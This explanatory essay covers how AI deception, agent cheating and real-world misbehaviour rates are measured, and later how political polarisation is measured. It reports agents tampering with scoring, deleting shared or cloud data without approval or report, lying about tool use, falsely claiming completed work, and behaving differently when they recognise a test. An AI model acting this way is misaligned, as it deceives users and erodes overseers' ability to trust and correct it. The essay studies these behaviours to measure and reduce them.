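*DeceptionBench* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) varies the pressure on models to deceive. Its 150 scenarios are split evenly among the economy, healthcare, education, social interaction and entertainment. Each scenario comes in two forms, one in which deception would serve the model's own interests and one in which it would please a user. At the first of three levels, the model gets a scenario without inducement. At the second, the prompt offers a reward or threatens a bad outcome. At the third, another AI model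 keeps rewriting the prompt over several turns until the tested model deceives or the conversation reaches its limit. (Another benchmark, by Ji and colleagues, is also called *DeceptionBench*.)

Huang and colleagues also tell the model to write its thoughts before its response. In one example, the model writes that exaggerating a product's features could increase sales, then tells the customer that the product uses the latest technology. A thought like this is evidence of an aim, which MASK doesn't test for. However, the model wrote the thought on request, so it may not describe the process that produced the response.

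They report that repeated pressure increases deception. The third level would probably show some increase even if pressure had no effect, because the test stops as soon as one attempt succeeds. A model with a constant 10% chance of deceiving on each turn would have a 65% chance of doing so at least once in ten turns. The deception rate on each turn would show whether the model's resistance weakens.

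### Looking for deception without pressure

A model that lies when a prompt pushes it to may just be following instructions. Wu and colleagues therefore look for deception where the prompt gives the model no reason to deceive. In their Contact Searching Questions, the model gets a list of who can contact whom among people with made-up names, and must say whether one person can reach another. If Ann can contact Ben and Ben can contact Cara, then Ann can contact Cara. Contact in one direction doesn't imply contact in the other, and a connection that doesn't follow from the list doesn't exist. Adding people makes the question harder.

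The deceptive intention score measures whether a model favours one kind of conclusion. It compares how often the model is right when a connection exists with how often it is right when there is none:

R = share right when connected / share right when not connected

If R is above 1, the model may be inclined to find connections, but it may also just like saying "yes". Wu and colleagues therefore ask each question in reverse as well, for example whether it is true that Ann can't contact Cara. The correct answer to a connected case is now "no". The score combines the two versions:

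intention score = log √(R for the direct question × R for the reversed question)

Here are two invented models.

| Share of questions answered correctly | Favours "yes" | Favours connections |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question, connected | 90% | 90% |
| Direct question, not connected | 45% | 45% |
| Reversed question, connected | 45% | 90% |
| Reversed question, not connected | 90% | 45% |
| Intention score | 0 | 0.69 |

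For the first model, R is 2 on direct questions and 0.5 on reversed ones, so the preference for "yes" cancels out. For the second model, R is 2 on both. A positive or negative score can indicate a hidden preference, and a score near zero means the test found none.

The deceptive behaviour score is the probability that the model answers a hard question incorrectly but correctly answers a simpler question about part of the same problem in the same conversation. Wu and colleagues treat the answer to the simpler question as the model's belief, based on research that suggests people are more likely to answer truthfully when a question takes little mental effort. They again combine the direct and reversed versions. If the probabilities are 20% and 5%, the score is √(0.20 × 0.05), or 10%.

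Wu and colleagues tested 16 models. For most, both scores rose together as the questions got harder, and more capable models did not always score lower. They interpret these results as widespread deception on harmless prompts.

### Deception or limited ability?

A model that answers an easy question correctly and then a hard one incorrectly may be deceptive, or it may lack the ability to answer the hard one. Wu and colleagues accept that the behaviour score alone can't distinguish the two. A model that solves 95% of easy questions and guesses on hard ones would have a behaviour score of about 48%, but its intention score would be zero because guesses favour neither conclusion. They therefore treat high values on both scores as strong evidence of deception.

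This rules out random guessing but not a systematic shortcut. For example, a model might lose track of the chain in 60% of hard questions and then assume that the connection exists. It would be right about every connected case and 40% of the unconnected ones, in both the direct and the reversed version, so its intention score would be log(1/0.4), or 0.92. If it still solved 95% of easy questions, its behaviour score on the unconnected cases would be 0.95 × 0.60, or 57%. Both scores would be high without any intention to deceive.

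The main results also fit this explanation. Harder questions give a model more chances to lose track, so both scores should rise with difficulty. More capable models don't always do better, which counts somewhat against the explanation, but a capable model can still use a bad shortcut. The scores show that models contradict themselves in a consistent direction, but not that a model knew the right answer when it gave the wrong one.

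Further experiments could help separate the explanations. A tester could have the model write out each link before answering the hard question. If the errors disappeared, the model had probably been losing track of the links. The tester could also keep the difficulty the same and change which answer serves a goal. If the errors then changed to favour the goal, deception would become more plausible. Shi and colleagues list comparing behaviour under different incentives among the main ways to detect strategic deception, along with inspecting written reasoning, comparing stated intentions with later actions, and probing a model's internal representations.

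### Scoring omissions and misleading framing

MASK and the Contact Searching Questions both test for false answers, but a model can also deceive by leaving out an important fact or framing true facts misleadingly. Few of the 50 benchmarks in Shi and colleagues' survey cover either tactic. Three touch on misleading framing, but none makes it the main subject. One includes misdirection in a social deduction game, one looks at assistants that go along with a user's framing, and one covers unethical persuasion. Shi and colleagues recommend that designers of factual tests add parallel versions that check whether a model reports all the relevant facts and frames them fairly.

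A text can mislead readers even if every sentence in it is true, so a tester can measure what readers come to believe. Suppose an assistant writes that "a striking 80% of patients recovered" after taking a drug, but omits that 78% of patients on a placebo also recovered. The drug therefore accounts for about 2 recoveries per 100 patients. The tester decides in advance to count any estimate above 20 as a false belief, then asks readers how many of every 100 patients recover because of the drug.

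To separate the effect of the omission from the effect of the wording, the tester writes four versions of the text and randomly assigns 500 readers to each. The table shows invented results for the share of readers who end up with the false belief.

| | Placebo figure left out | Placebo figure included |
|---|---|---|
| Promotional wording | 65% | 35% |
| Neutral wording | 50% | 15% |

The assistant's actual text (top left) left 50 percentage points more readers with the false belief than the complete, neutral version did. Leaving out the placebo figure added 30 points with the promotional wording and 35 with the neutral wording. The promotional wording added 15 points without the placebo figure and 20 with it. With groups of this size, each difference has a margin of error of about 6 points. A fifth group that read nothing would show how many people already held the false belief.

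One misleading answer doesn't make an assistant systematically deceptive, so the tester would need to repeat the experiment on a random sample of its answers and look for a pattern. For example, if an assistant left out unfavourable facts about its developer's products but not about competitors' products, readers would form mistaken beliefs that consistently favour the developer. Carelessness alone would be less likely to produce that pattern.

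This method directly tests the definition based on false beliefs, without requiring anyone to decide whether models have minds. However, it ignores intent, so a model whose lies nobody believes would score zero. Paying thousands of readers is expensive, and AI models could replace some of them only if testers first showed that the models' beliefs changed in the same way as people's.

### What cheating has in common with deception

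Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, and they can mislead people through what they do as well as what they write. In December 2026, the safety-testing company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each of the 20 models covered is scored by the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

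Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring system, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a forbidden boundary. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

An agent that rigs a test and submits the result can leave its user falsely believing that the work is done, and in that respect cheating resembles deception. But an agent that breaks a rule and openly reports it deceives nobody, and an agent can lie about its work without breaking any other rule. A cheating rate can therefore measure deception only if the tester also records what the agent disclosed.

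The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined cheating and disclosure in tests of hacking ability. It counted an action as cheating if the model went outside the task's scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. AISI used an AI grader to search the records and treats the results as lower bounds because the grader may have missed some cases. According to a Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), and Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate of the five models, at 7.8%. AISI cautioned that cheating does not imply a humanlike intention to deceive.

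The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that when AISI asked the models afterwards, they called their conduct wrong less than half the time. They need not have lied in the other cases. A model might describe its actions accurately but argue that the rules allowed them, or might fail to recognise them as cheating. A tester could adapt MASK's method by showing the model an anonymous record of the same actions and asking whether they break the rules. If the model says they do but denies cheating when asked about its own run, it has contradicted its answer about the anonymous record.

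Suppose an agent cheats in 14 of 100 runs. It reports 5 of these unprompted, admits another 4 when asked, and denies the other 5, even though it recognises them as cheating in the anonymous records. The cheating rate is 14%, the rate of cheating it did not report unprompted is 9%, and the rate of lying about cheating is 5%.

A low score for lying also doesn't guarantee a low score for cheating. Grok 4.6 lied in 1.90% of cases on MASK-Rectified. Its successor, Grok 4.7, cheated in 50.9% of runs on Gray Swan's test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The gap may partly reflect changes between the two versions. But a developer who reported only the lying score would leave out misconduct that matters to anyone relying on an agent's work.

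## Estimating how often bad outputs occur in real use

To find out how often ordinary users get a bad reply, a developer needs a sample of ordinary use. GPT-4o lied in 44.5% of the MASK examples, but that figure doesn't estimate how often it lied to ChatGPT users at the time, because MASK's prompts are meant to make a model lie and few users write such prompts.

### Why a score on hard prompts is not a rate

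OpenAI tests new models on "Challenging Prompts", real user prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The table compares GPT-5.4's results on these prompts with its rates of misbehaviour in actual use, both from Williams and colleagues.

| Type of disallowed content | Bad replies to hard prompts | Bad replies in real use, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
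| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 |

In testing, GPT-5.4 failed 2.5 times as often on violence prompts as on sexual ones, but in real use disallowed sexual content was eight times as common as disallowed violent content. Test scores depend on how hard the chosen prompts are, while rates in real use also depend on how often users ask for each kind of content.

Hard prompts also miss some faults. All four models in the study scored 0% on the extremism prompts, although the rate in real use rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. People can also only write tests for faults they have thought of. A new fault, calculator hacking, appeared with GPT-5.1, which used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search.

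Models may also recognise a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether records of conversations came from real use or from an evaluation. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from every group of traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Obvious clues such as exam-style questions seemed to reveal the tests. If a model behaves better when it notices a test, its score will understate how often it produces bad outputs in real use.

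Scores on hard prompts can give poor estimates of how often a model produces bad replies in real use. For each category, Williams and colleagues fitted a line to the scores and real rates of three earlier models, then used it to predict the rate for GPT-5.4. For help with non-violent crime, the line predicted 0.7 bad replies per 100,000, but the real rate was 11.4.

### Simulating a release

In OpenAI's alternative, deployment simulation, researchers remove identifying details from a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, then have the new model write the next reply in each. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers add any that matter to their list of categories. They then freeze the grader's instructions for each category so that nobody can adjust them later to fit the results.

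The forecast is the share of simulated replies that the grader flags, and the researchers register it publicly. After release, they run the same grader on real conversations with the new model. Suppose the grader flags 40 of 200,000 simulated replies and later flags 175 of 700,000 real ones. The forecast is then 20 per 100,000, and the rate in real use is 25 per 100,000.

Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories, including disallowed content and deceptive behaviour. They made the GPT-5.4 forecasts without seeing the outcomes, but applied the method to the earlier releases in hindsight.

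In the nine categories that also had hard-prompt tests, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the hard prompts predicted 7 (54%). Three of the hard prompts' six misses were on extremism, where the hard prompts always scored 0% and so could not predict any change. On the other ten changes, the simulation was right nine times and the hard prompts seven times. The simulation still did better, but ten changes are too few to show by how much.

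### Scoring a forecast

Predicting the right direction is easier than predicting the right rate. Williams and colleagues mostly describe errors in rates as multiplicative errors, dividing the larger of the forecast and the real rate by the smaller. A forecast that is half or double the real rate therefore has an error of 2. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as 1.5. For a fault that occurs 10 times per 100,000 turns, that would mean a forecast of either 15 or about 6.7 per 100,000.

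The ratio breaks down if one of the rates is zero. To prevent this, the researchers add half a case to the count, a method called Jeffreys smoothing:

smoothed rate = (K + ½) / (N + 1)

K is the number of flagged replies and N is the total number of replies. If none of 100,000 replies are flagged, the smoothed rate is about 0.5 per 100,000.

For their formal tests, they used the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which measures how surprising the outcome is if the forecast rate p is correct. Lower is better:

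NLL = −[K × ln(p) + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)]

This is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they actually believe. Suppose a developer believes that a fault will occur 20 times in 100,000 turns. If that belief is correct, forecasting 20 gives an expected score of 190.3, where lower is better. Forecasting 10 to make the model look safer gives 194.2, and forecasting 40 to be cautious gives 196.5.

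The two measures can disagree about who forecast better. Here are two invented forecasters, scored on 100,000 turns.

| | What happened | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common fault | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Rare fault | 4 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Average multiplicative error | | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Total NLL | | 1,525.9 | 1,492.8 |

B has the better NLL even though its forecast for the rare fault was wrong by a factor of ten. That forecast was less than four cases too low, while A's forecast for the common fault was 100 cases too low. If the rare fault is the dangerous one, multiplicative error is the more useful measure.

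### Where the simulation failed

A developer can also forecast without simulation by assuming that each category's rate per 100,000 turns will stay the same as the previous model's. The simulation of GPT-5.4 had a better negative log-likelihood (NLL) than this baseline in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average NLL was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Three categories had the most influence on this result.

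| | Unchanged rate (GPT-5.2) | Simulation | Real rate (GPT-5.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the large rise in lying about tools, which the baseline missed. It did badly on fabricated facts, where a model presents something as true even though its own reasoning indicates otherwise. Without that category, the simulation's average would have been better than the baseline's. Its predictions were closer than the baseline's for 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9.

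The error on calculator hacking is the most worrying, because this deceptive behaviour was forecast almost to disappear and instead became three times as common. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates, but the largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the simulation and the live system rather than from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

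The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, but these did not significantly beat either the unchanged rates or the hard prompts. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before looking at the outcomes. After looking, they corrected two mistakes in the baselines. In one, they had entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. Both corrections reduced the simulation's advantage.

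### What a count of zero means

A fault may still exist even if a sample contains no cases of it. When the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases in n independent turns is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is the 95% upper limit on the rate, a result known as the rule of three. With no cases in 100,000 turns, the rate could be as high as 3 per 100,000. A limit of one in 10 million requires 30 million turns without a case. If the grader catches only half of real cases, the limit doubles.

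Discovering an unknown fault takes more data than counting a known one, because an audit might miss a single odd reply. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would reliably detect a new fault if it appeared at least ten times. With about 700,000 turns, this gave a detection threshold of 2.86 per 100,000 turns, compared with 0.43 under the rule of three. A fault at the 2.86 rate would be expected to appear 20 times in the sample, and the chance of it appearing fewer than ten times is 0.5%.

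Ordinary samples are poorly suited to measuring rare disasters. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Researchers could deliberately sample more of the risky conversations and weight the results to correct for the oversampling. But this won't help if a new model's abilities create risks that no past conversation would trigger, so developers still need red teaming to find those risks.

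### Rates in system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the document that gives the new model's safety results, reports that the flagship version, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave disallowed replies to hard prompts about gore 29.2% of the time. OpenAI warns that such error rates do not represent average traffic. A separate chart forecasts rates in real use, such as 8.6 replies per 100,000 that break the harassment policy.

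This 8.6 may not be comparable with GPT-5.4's 63.4, because OpenAI changed its simulation significantly between the two estimates. The 86% difference may therefore not reflect a real fall in harassment. For the same reason, OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 against what happened. Forecasts are much less useful when nobody can check them, and OpenAI says it will prioritise such checks in future cards.

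The card's safer comparison is between simulations of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 on the same kind of conversations, since many simulation errors should affect both. Disallowed sexual content rose by 40%, from 0.05% of replies for GPT-5.5 to 0.07% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and bad responses on mental health fell by about 40%. OpenAI also forecast a drop of about 30% in false claims to have completed work.

OpenAI used Fisher's exact test to decide which changes were more than noise. The test calculates how likely a difference at least this large would be if the true rates were equal. With 50 cases in 100,000 replies from one model and 70 in 100,000 from another, the probability is about 8%, which falls below OpenAI's threshold of 10%, so the change counts as more than noise. With 5 and 7 cases instead, the increase is still 40%, but the probability is 77%. OpenAI did not adjust for testing many categories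 at once. If it tested 20 categories and none had changed, up to two would still fall below the threshold on average.

Noise also limits how accurate a simulation can appear. OpenAI reran GPT-5.5 on its own conversations and found median errors of 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for deceptive and other misaligned behaviour. OpenAI's formula for sampling noise implies that, with ten cases in each sample, even a perfect simulation would appear to be off by more than a factor of two about 10% of the time.

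OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the method to agents, using 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. Another AI model simulates the tools so that the unreleased agent can't damage live systems. The grader flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without approval, in 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's (0.135%).

But Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. On tasks where neither model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Those tasks may include cases where a model recognised the test but didn't mention it in its reasoning. OpenAI also found that Astra reveals less about its misbehaviour in its reasoning, which the grader relies on, so some of the fall in flags may come from misbehaviour the grader missed.

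### What outsiders can do

Independent researchers can't see private conversations, but they can run the same kind of simulation on public ones. Sheahan and Carroll of OpenAI tested this in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026). They used WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. The users got free access to ChatGPT models and agreed to the release of their anonymised chats. Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models write new final replies in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of bad outputs with the rates in real use.

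Estimates from the public data were rough but useful, and 95% of them were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. For three of the models, Williams and colleagues found an average error of 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent private data. Estimates from WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

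Estimates from WildChat were much less accurate for faults involving tools and long tasks, such as lying about tools. Errors in six such categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. WildChat contains few such conversations, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages. Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, but hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold.

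Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four developers on 10,000 WildChat prompts, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply was misaligned in any way. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, the WildChat and Petri rankings were nearly identical (a rank correlation of 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether this is because ordinary chats reveal how models behave when the stakes are high or because Petri's overall scores largely reflect ordinary faults. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

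### Whose conversations, and whose graders?

OpenAI's estimates of how often ChatGPT gives bad replies cover only users who let the company use their data, and people who refuse may have different conversations. Suppose 70% of traffic comes from users who agree and has 20 bad replies per 100,000, while the rest has 60. The overall rate would be 32 per 100,000, but a larger sample from users who agree would still give an estimate of about 20.

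The simulation also replaces only one reply. Real users react to what a model writes, so a small falsehood early on can make the rest of the conversation much worse. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates in early experiments. However, their grader labels only the last reply, so the rates would not include harm that builds up over many replies that are each acceptable on their own.

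OpenAI also builds the graders, and uses the same ones before and after release. Comparing the two sets of results therefore tests whether the company can predict its graders' output, but not whether the graders are right. If a grader misses half of all lies in both samples, a forecast of 10 per 100,000 can match the measured rate while the true rate is 20. To check the graders, independent people would have to label a random sample of real replies, including ones the graders did not flag, but outsiders have no access to those replies.

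## Measuring polarisation in a population

Polarisation is a property of a population, not of a model's output, so researchers mostly measure it by surveying people. The word can mean at least five things: opinions on an issue spread further apart, opinions gather into two camps with few people in between, opinions on separate issues line up with one another and with party, supporters of one party dislike the other side more, or people stop seeing or hearing those who disagree with them. Ideological polarisation concerns people's positions on issues, while affective polarisation is dislike of the opposing side relative to one's own.

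Many of these distinctions come from DiMaggio, Evans and Bryson's *Have Americans' Social Attitudes Become More Polarized?* (1996), which tested the popular belief that Americans were splitting into camps. They defined polarisation as the extent of disagreement, not how rudely people express it. Using two national surveys covering 1972 to 1994, they found little evidence that polarisation had grown, except on abortion and between Republicans and Democrats.

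*Understanding Polarization* (Bramson, Grim and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes nine senses of polarisation for opinions on a single scale, such as the distance between the extremes, the number of groups and the agreement within each group. For any two of the nine, it is possible to construct a case in which polarisation rises in one sense but stays the same or falls in the other.

### Two populations with the same variance

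Suppose a survey places people's views on a tax on a scale where 0 is neutral. In population A, half the people are at −1 and half at +1. In population B, an eighth are at −2, three quarters at 0 and an eighth at +2. The usual measure of spread is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean:

variance = Σᵢ shareᵢ × (positionᵢ − mean)²

The variance is 1 in both populations, although A consists of two opposing camps and most of B is neutral. The economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray proposed an index in 1994 that does separate them. They assumed that people feel more antagonism when they are further from others and when more people share their own position:

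index = Σᵢ Σⱼ shareᵢ^(1+a) × shareⱼ × distance between i and j

The sum covers every pair of groups in both directions, and the parameter a sets how much the size of a person's own group matters. With a = 1, each camp in A contributes 0.5² × 0.5 × 2, or 0.25, so the index is 0.5. For B, the index is about 0.34.

| | A: two camps | B: neutral majority, two fringes |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the extremes | 2 | 4 |
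| Variance | 1 | 1 |
| Average distance from the mean | 1 | 0.5 |
| Esteban-Ray index (a = 1) | 0.5 | 0.34 |
| Kurtosis | −2 | 1 |

Population B is more polarised than population A when measured by the distance between its extremes, but A is more polarised on the Esteban-Ray index. Someone worried about violence from small extreme groups might reasonably care more about B, while someone worried about a parliament that can't form a majority for anything would care more about A.

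The last row is the statistic that DiMaggio and colleagues used to detect two camps:

kurtosis = average of (position − mean)⁴ / variance² − 3

Excess kurtosis is 0 for a bell curve and −2 for two equal camps. But *The Wasserstein Bipolarization Index* (2024) cites the sociologists Ted Mouw and Michael Sobel, who pointed out that kurtosis does not measure bimodality, the presence of two peaks. If 79% of people are in one camp and 21% in the other, with nobody in between, excess kurtosis is almost exactly 0, as it would be for a bell curve.

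The Esteban-Ray index can fall sharply even when opinions barely change. If each camp in population A splits into two equal halves, 0.02 apart, the index falls from 0.5 to 0.25, because each person now shares an exact position with half as many people. A finer answer scale could have the same effect, so one should compare values only between surveys with the same answer categories.

The standard form of the index also assumes that antagonism keeps growing in proportion to distance. If the camps in A moved to −2 and +2, the index would double to 1. But people may already be as hostile as they will get at a distance of 2, and an index that capped the distance there would stay at 0.5. Crespo and Raventós-Pujol (2025), in *Revisiting the Measurement of Polarization*, show that dropping only one of Esteban and Ray's axioms allows this change. They also found that the full set of axioms allowed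 so few indices only because Esteban and Ray treated people as infinitely divisible. Without that assumption, more indices satisfy all the axioms, and some of these avoid counterintuitive rankings that the original index produces. Crespo and Raventós-Pujol therefore suggest revisiting studies that used the original index and concluded that polarisation had no effect.

### The questions can create the result

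All these formulas treat positions as quantities, but survey answers are often only ranks. DiMaggio and colleagues scored four ranked answers about abortion from 1 to 4 and found growing polarisation. Mouw and Sobel (2001), in *Culture Wars and Opinion Polarization*, reanalysed this question with methods for ranked data and found little support for that conclusion. The survey's two middle answers also changed in 1980. The survey included both versions that year, and DiMaggio and colleagues acknowledge that the new one produced slightly more polarised responses.

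A population can also look united because the survey didn't ask about what divides it. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman, 2026) combined surveys of 2.13 million people in 155 countries and measured the spread of opinion on five dimensions. Iraq was at the 15th percentile for division on social issues but at the 88th for division on commitment to democracy. It would look fairly undivided on a Western left-right scale.

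Even with five dimensions, the results depend heavily on the choice of survey. When two survey programmes covered the same country, their profiles of how divided it was on each dimension had an average correlation of only 0.17, compared with 0.49 for two rounds of the same programme. The most divisive dimension was the same in both programmes 41% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that their results describe each public as its surveys measure it. They have no estimates of change over time, so the study can't show whether polarisation is rising.

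### Opinions that line up with party

Opinion on an issue can become more closely tied to party even if the country as a whole is no more divided. In an invented example, two parties are the same size, and each person scores +1 if they favour a policy and −1 if they oppose it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Party A supporters in favour | 50% | 80% |
| Party B supporters in favour | 50% | 20% |
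| Everyone in favour | 50% | 50% |
| Variance | 1 | 1 |
| Difference between party averages | 0 | 1.2 |
| Share of variance explained by party | 0% | 36% |

People may have changed their minds to fit their party, or kept their opinions and changed party. A researcher can't tell which happened by comparing two separate samples, and needs to survey the same people twice.

Opinions can also line up with one another. DiMaggio and colleagues imagine a world in which everyone holds an extreme view on every issue but picks a side on each by tossing a coin. Opinion on every issue would be as polarised as possible, but people who disagreed about abortion would agree about taxes half the time. DiMaggio and colleagues expect such a society to suffer gridlock rather than civil strife. They measured the link between opinions with Cronbach's alpha, where k is the number of questions:

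alpha = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of each answer / variance of the total score)

For two questions scored −1 or +1, alpha is 0 if people answer each question by a separate coin toss, and 1 if each person's two answers match. Adding questions tends to raise alpha, so comparisons over time need to use the same questions.

Strong links between people's views on different issues are unusual. Ibrahim and colleagues found a correlation of 0.54 between people's social and economic positions in the United States, but the median across 96 countries was 0.01. Parties can also divide people who hold similar opinions, and a measure based only on issues would miss this. In Lebanon, whether someone is Sunni or Shia predicts almost perfectly which party they feel closest to, but explains less than 1% of the variation in their commitment to democracy.

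### Dislike of the other side

Surveys usually measure affective polarisation with a feeling thermometer, on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). In a two-party system, the score is a subtraction:

thermometer gap = rating of own party − rating of the other party

The same fall in the gap can have opposite meanings, as these invented averages show.

| | Own party | Other party | Gap |
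|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80 | 30 | 50 |
| People warm to their opponents | 80 | 35 | 45 |
| People cool towards their own side | 75 | 30 | 45 |
| People cool towards both | 70 | 25 | 45 |

In the last row, people dislike their opponents more than before, yet affective polarisation has fallen. *Appraising Measurements of Affective Polarisation in Multiparty Systems* (Vanagt, 2024) describes a similar case in the United States, where a common index fell between 2012 and 2016 because people's warmth towards their own party declined by more than their hostility towards the other party grew. Publishing both ratings makes it clear how each one changed.

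The average gap can also change because people start or stop identifying with a party. Suppose 50 people with strong loyalties have a gap of 60 and 50 with weak loyalties have a gap of 20, for an average of 40. If half of those with weak loyalties stop identifying with any party, the average among the remaining partisans rises to about 47, even if nobody's feelings towards either party have changed.

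Where there are several parties, there is no single "other side" to subtract. The political scientist Markus Wagner proposed measuring how much each person's ratings vary across the parties, giving more weight to larger parties. Leininger, Grünewald and Buntfuß (2024), in *Ideological and Affective Polarization in Multiparty Systems*, describe it as essentially a weighted standard deviation:

person's score = √[Σ over parties of vote share × (rating − person's weighted average rating)²]

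The country's score is the average of individual scores, including those of people who identify with no party. With two parties of equal size, each person's score is half the difference between their ratings of the two parties.

The score gives larger parties more weight because hostility towards them affects politics more than hostility towards tiny ones, but this also makes the score depend on election results. Suppose everyone rates two mainstream parties 9 out of 10 and a radical party 0. If the radical party has 5% of the vote, the score is 1.96. If its share grows to 20%, the score rises to 3.6, even though everyone's ratings stay the same. Recalculating the score with fixed vote shares shows how much of a change comes from changes in people's ratings. The date of the survey also matters. Leininger and colleagues cite research showing that affective polarisation drops sharply after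 an election.

### What the thermometer measures

A person who rates the other party 20 out of 100 on a feeling thermometer may be thinking of its leaders, its voters or both. Druckman and Levendusky (2019) found that people answering questions about the other party think more of its politicians than of its voters, and that they dislike the politicians more. The usual thermometer question therefore overstates how much people dislike fellow citizens who vote differently. *What Do We Measure When We Measure Affective Polarization across Countries?* (2023) found that feelings towards parties and towards their supporters were related in ten countries with varied party systems, but more closely in some countries than in others. Ranking countries by feelings towards parties may therefore produce a different order from ranking them by feelings towards voters.

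*(Mis)estimating Affective Polarization* (Druckman, Klar and colleagues, 2022) found that even questions about voters exaggerate hostility when they are vague, because people think of inaccurate stereotypes of the other party's members. A question could instead describe a particular person, such as a neighbour who votes for the other party but rarely talks about politics.

Vanagt compared several measures in a 2020 survey of 2,174 people in Belgium and the Netherlands. Dislike of opposing parties and dislike of their voters correlated at 0.72, but Wagner's index correlated with the dislike measures at only 0.10 to 0.19. One reason may be that a person who detests every party equally scores zero on Wagner's index. Vanagt also measured social distance, meaning how people would feel about having a supporter of a disliked party as a close friend or partner. People with higher dislike or social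 distance were less satisfied with democracy, but people with higher scores on Wagner's index were not. Whether a study finds that polarisation goes with dissatisfaction could therefore depend on the measure it uses.

There is only weak evidence that affective polarisation makes citizens abandon democratic rules when their own side would benefit, although many people worry about it for this reason. In 2023, a team led by Jan Voelkel reported that interventions which made Americans less hostile to the other party did not reliably reduce their anti-democratic attitudes. Experiments by David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and Sean Westwood also found no clear effect of this hostility on support for democratic norms, although some earlier work had found a link. Surveys meant to track support for democracy should therefore measure it directly, for example by asking respondents whether a president from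 their own party may ignore a court ruling.

### Separation in networks

People may also sort themselves, or a platform's algorithm may sort them, into groups that see different material. Bramson and colleagues call this segregation rather than opinion polarisation, because it may cause or reflect divided opinions but is not a feature of the opinions. For example, two groups could read different newspapers and still agree about taxes.

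Banim (2025), in *Very Large Online Platforms*, describes a measure that the peacebuilding organisation Build Up has piloted in Kenya. Volunteers let an app collect posts from their social media feeds, and researchers record which accounts each person follows or has seen. They then calculate the total correlation:

total correlation = Σₖ H(Xₖ) − H(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ)

Xₖ is 1 if a randomly chosen volunteer follows or has seen account k, and 0 if not. H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 2 bits for two independent tosses. The total correlation is zero if seeing one account gives no information about which others a person sees. Here are three possibilities for a left-wing and a right-wing account, each seen by half the volunteers.

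| Who sees the two accounts | Total correlation |
|---|---|
| A quarter see both, a quarter only the left-wing one, a quarter only the right-wing one, a quarter neither | 0 bits |
| Half see only the left-wing one, half only the right-wing one | 1 bit |
| Half see both, half see neither | 1 bit |

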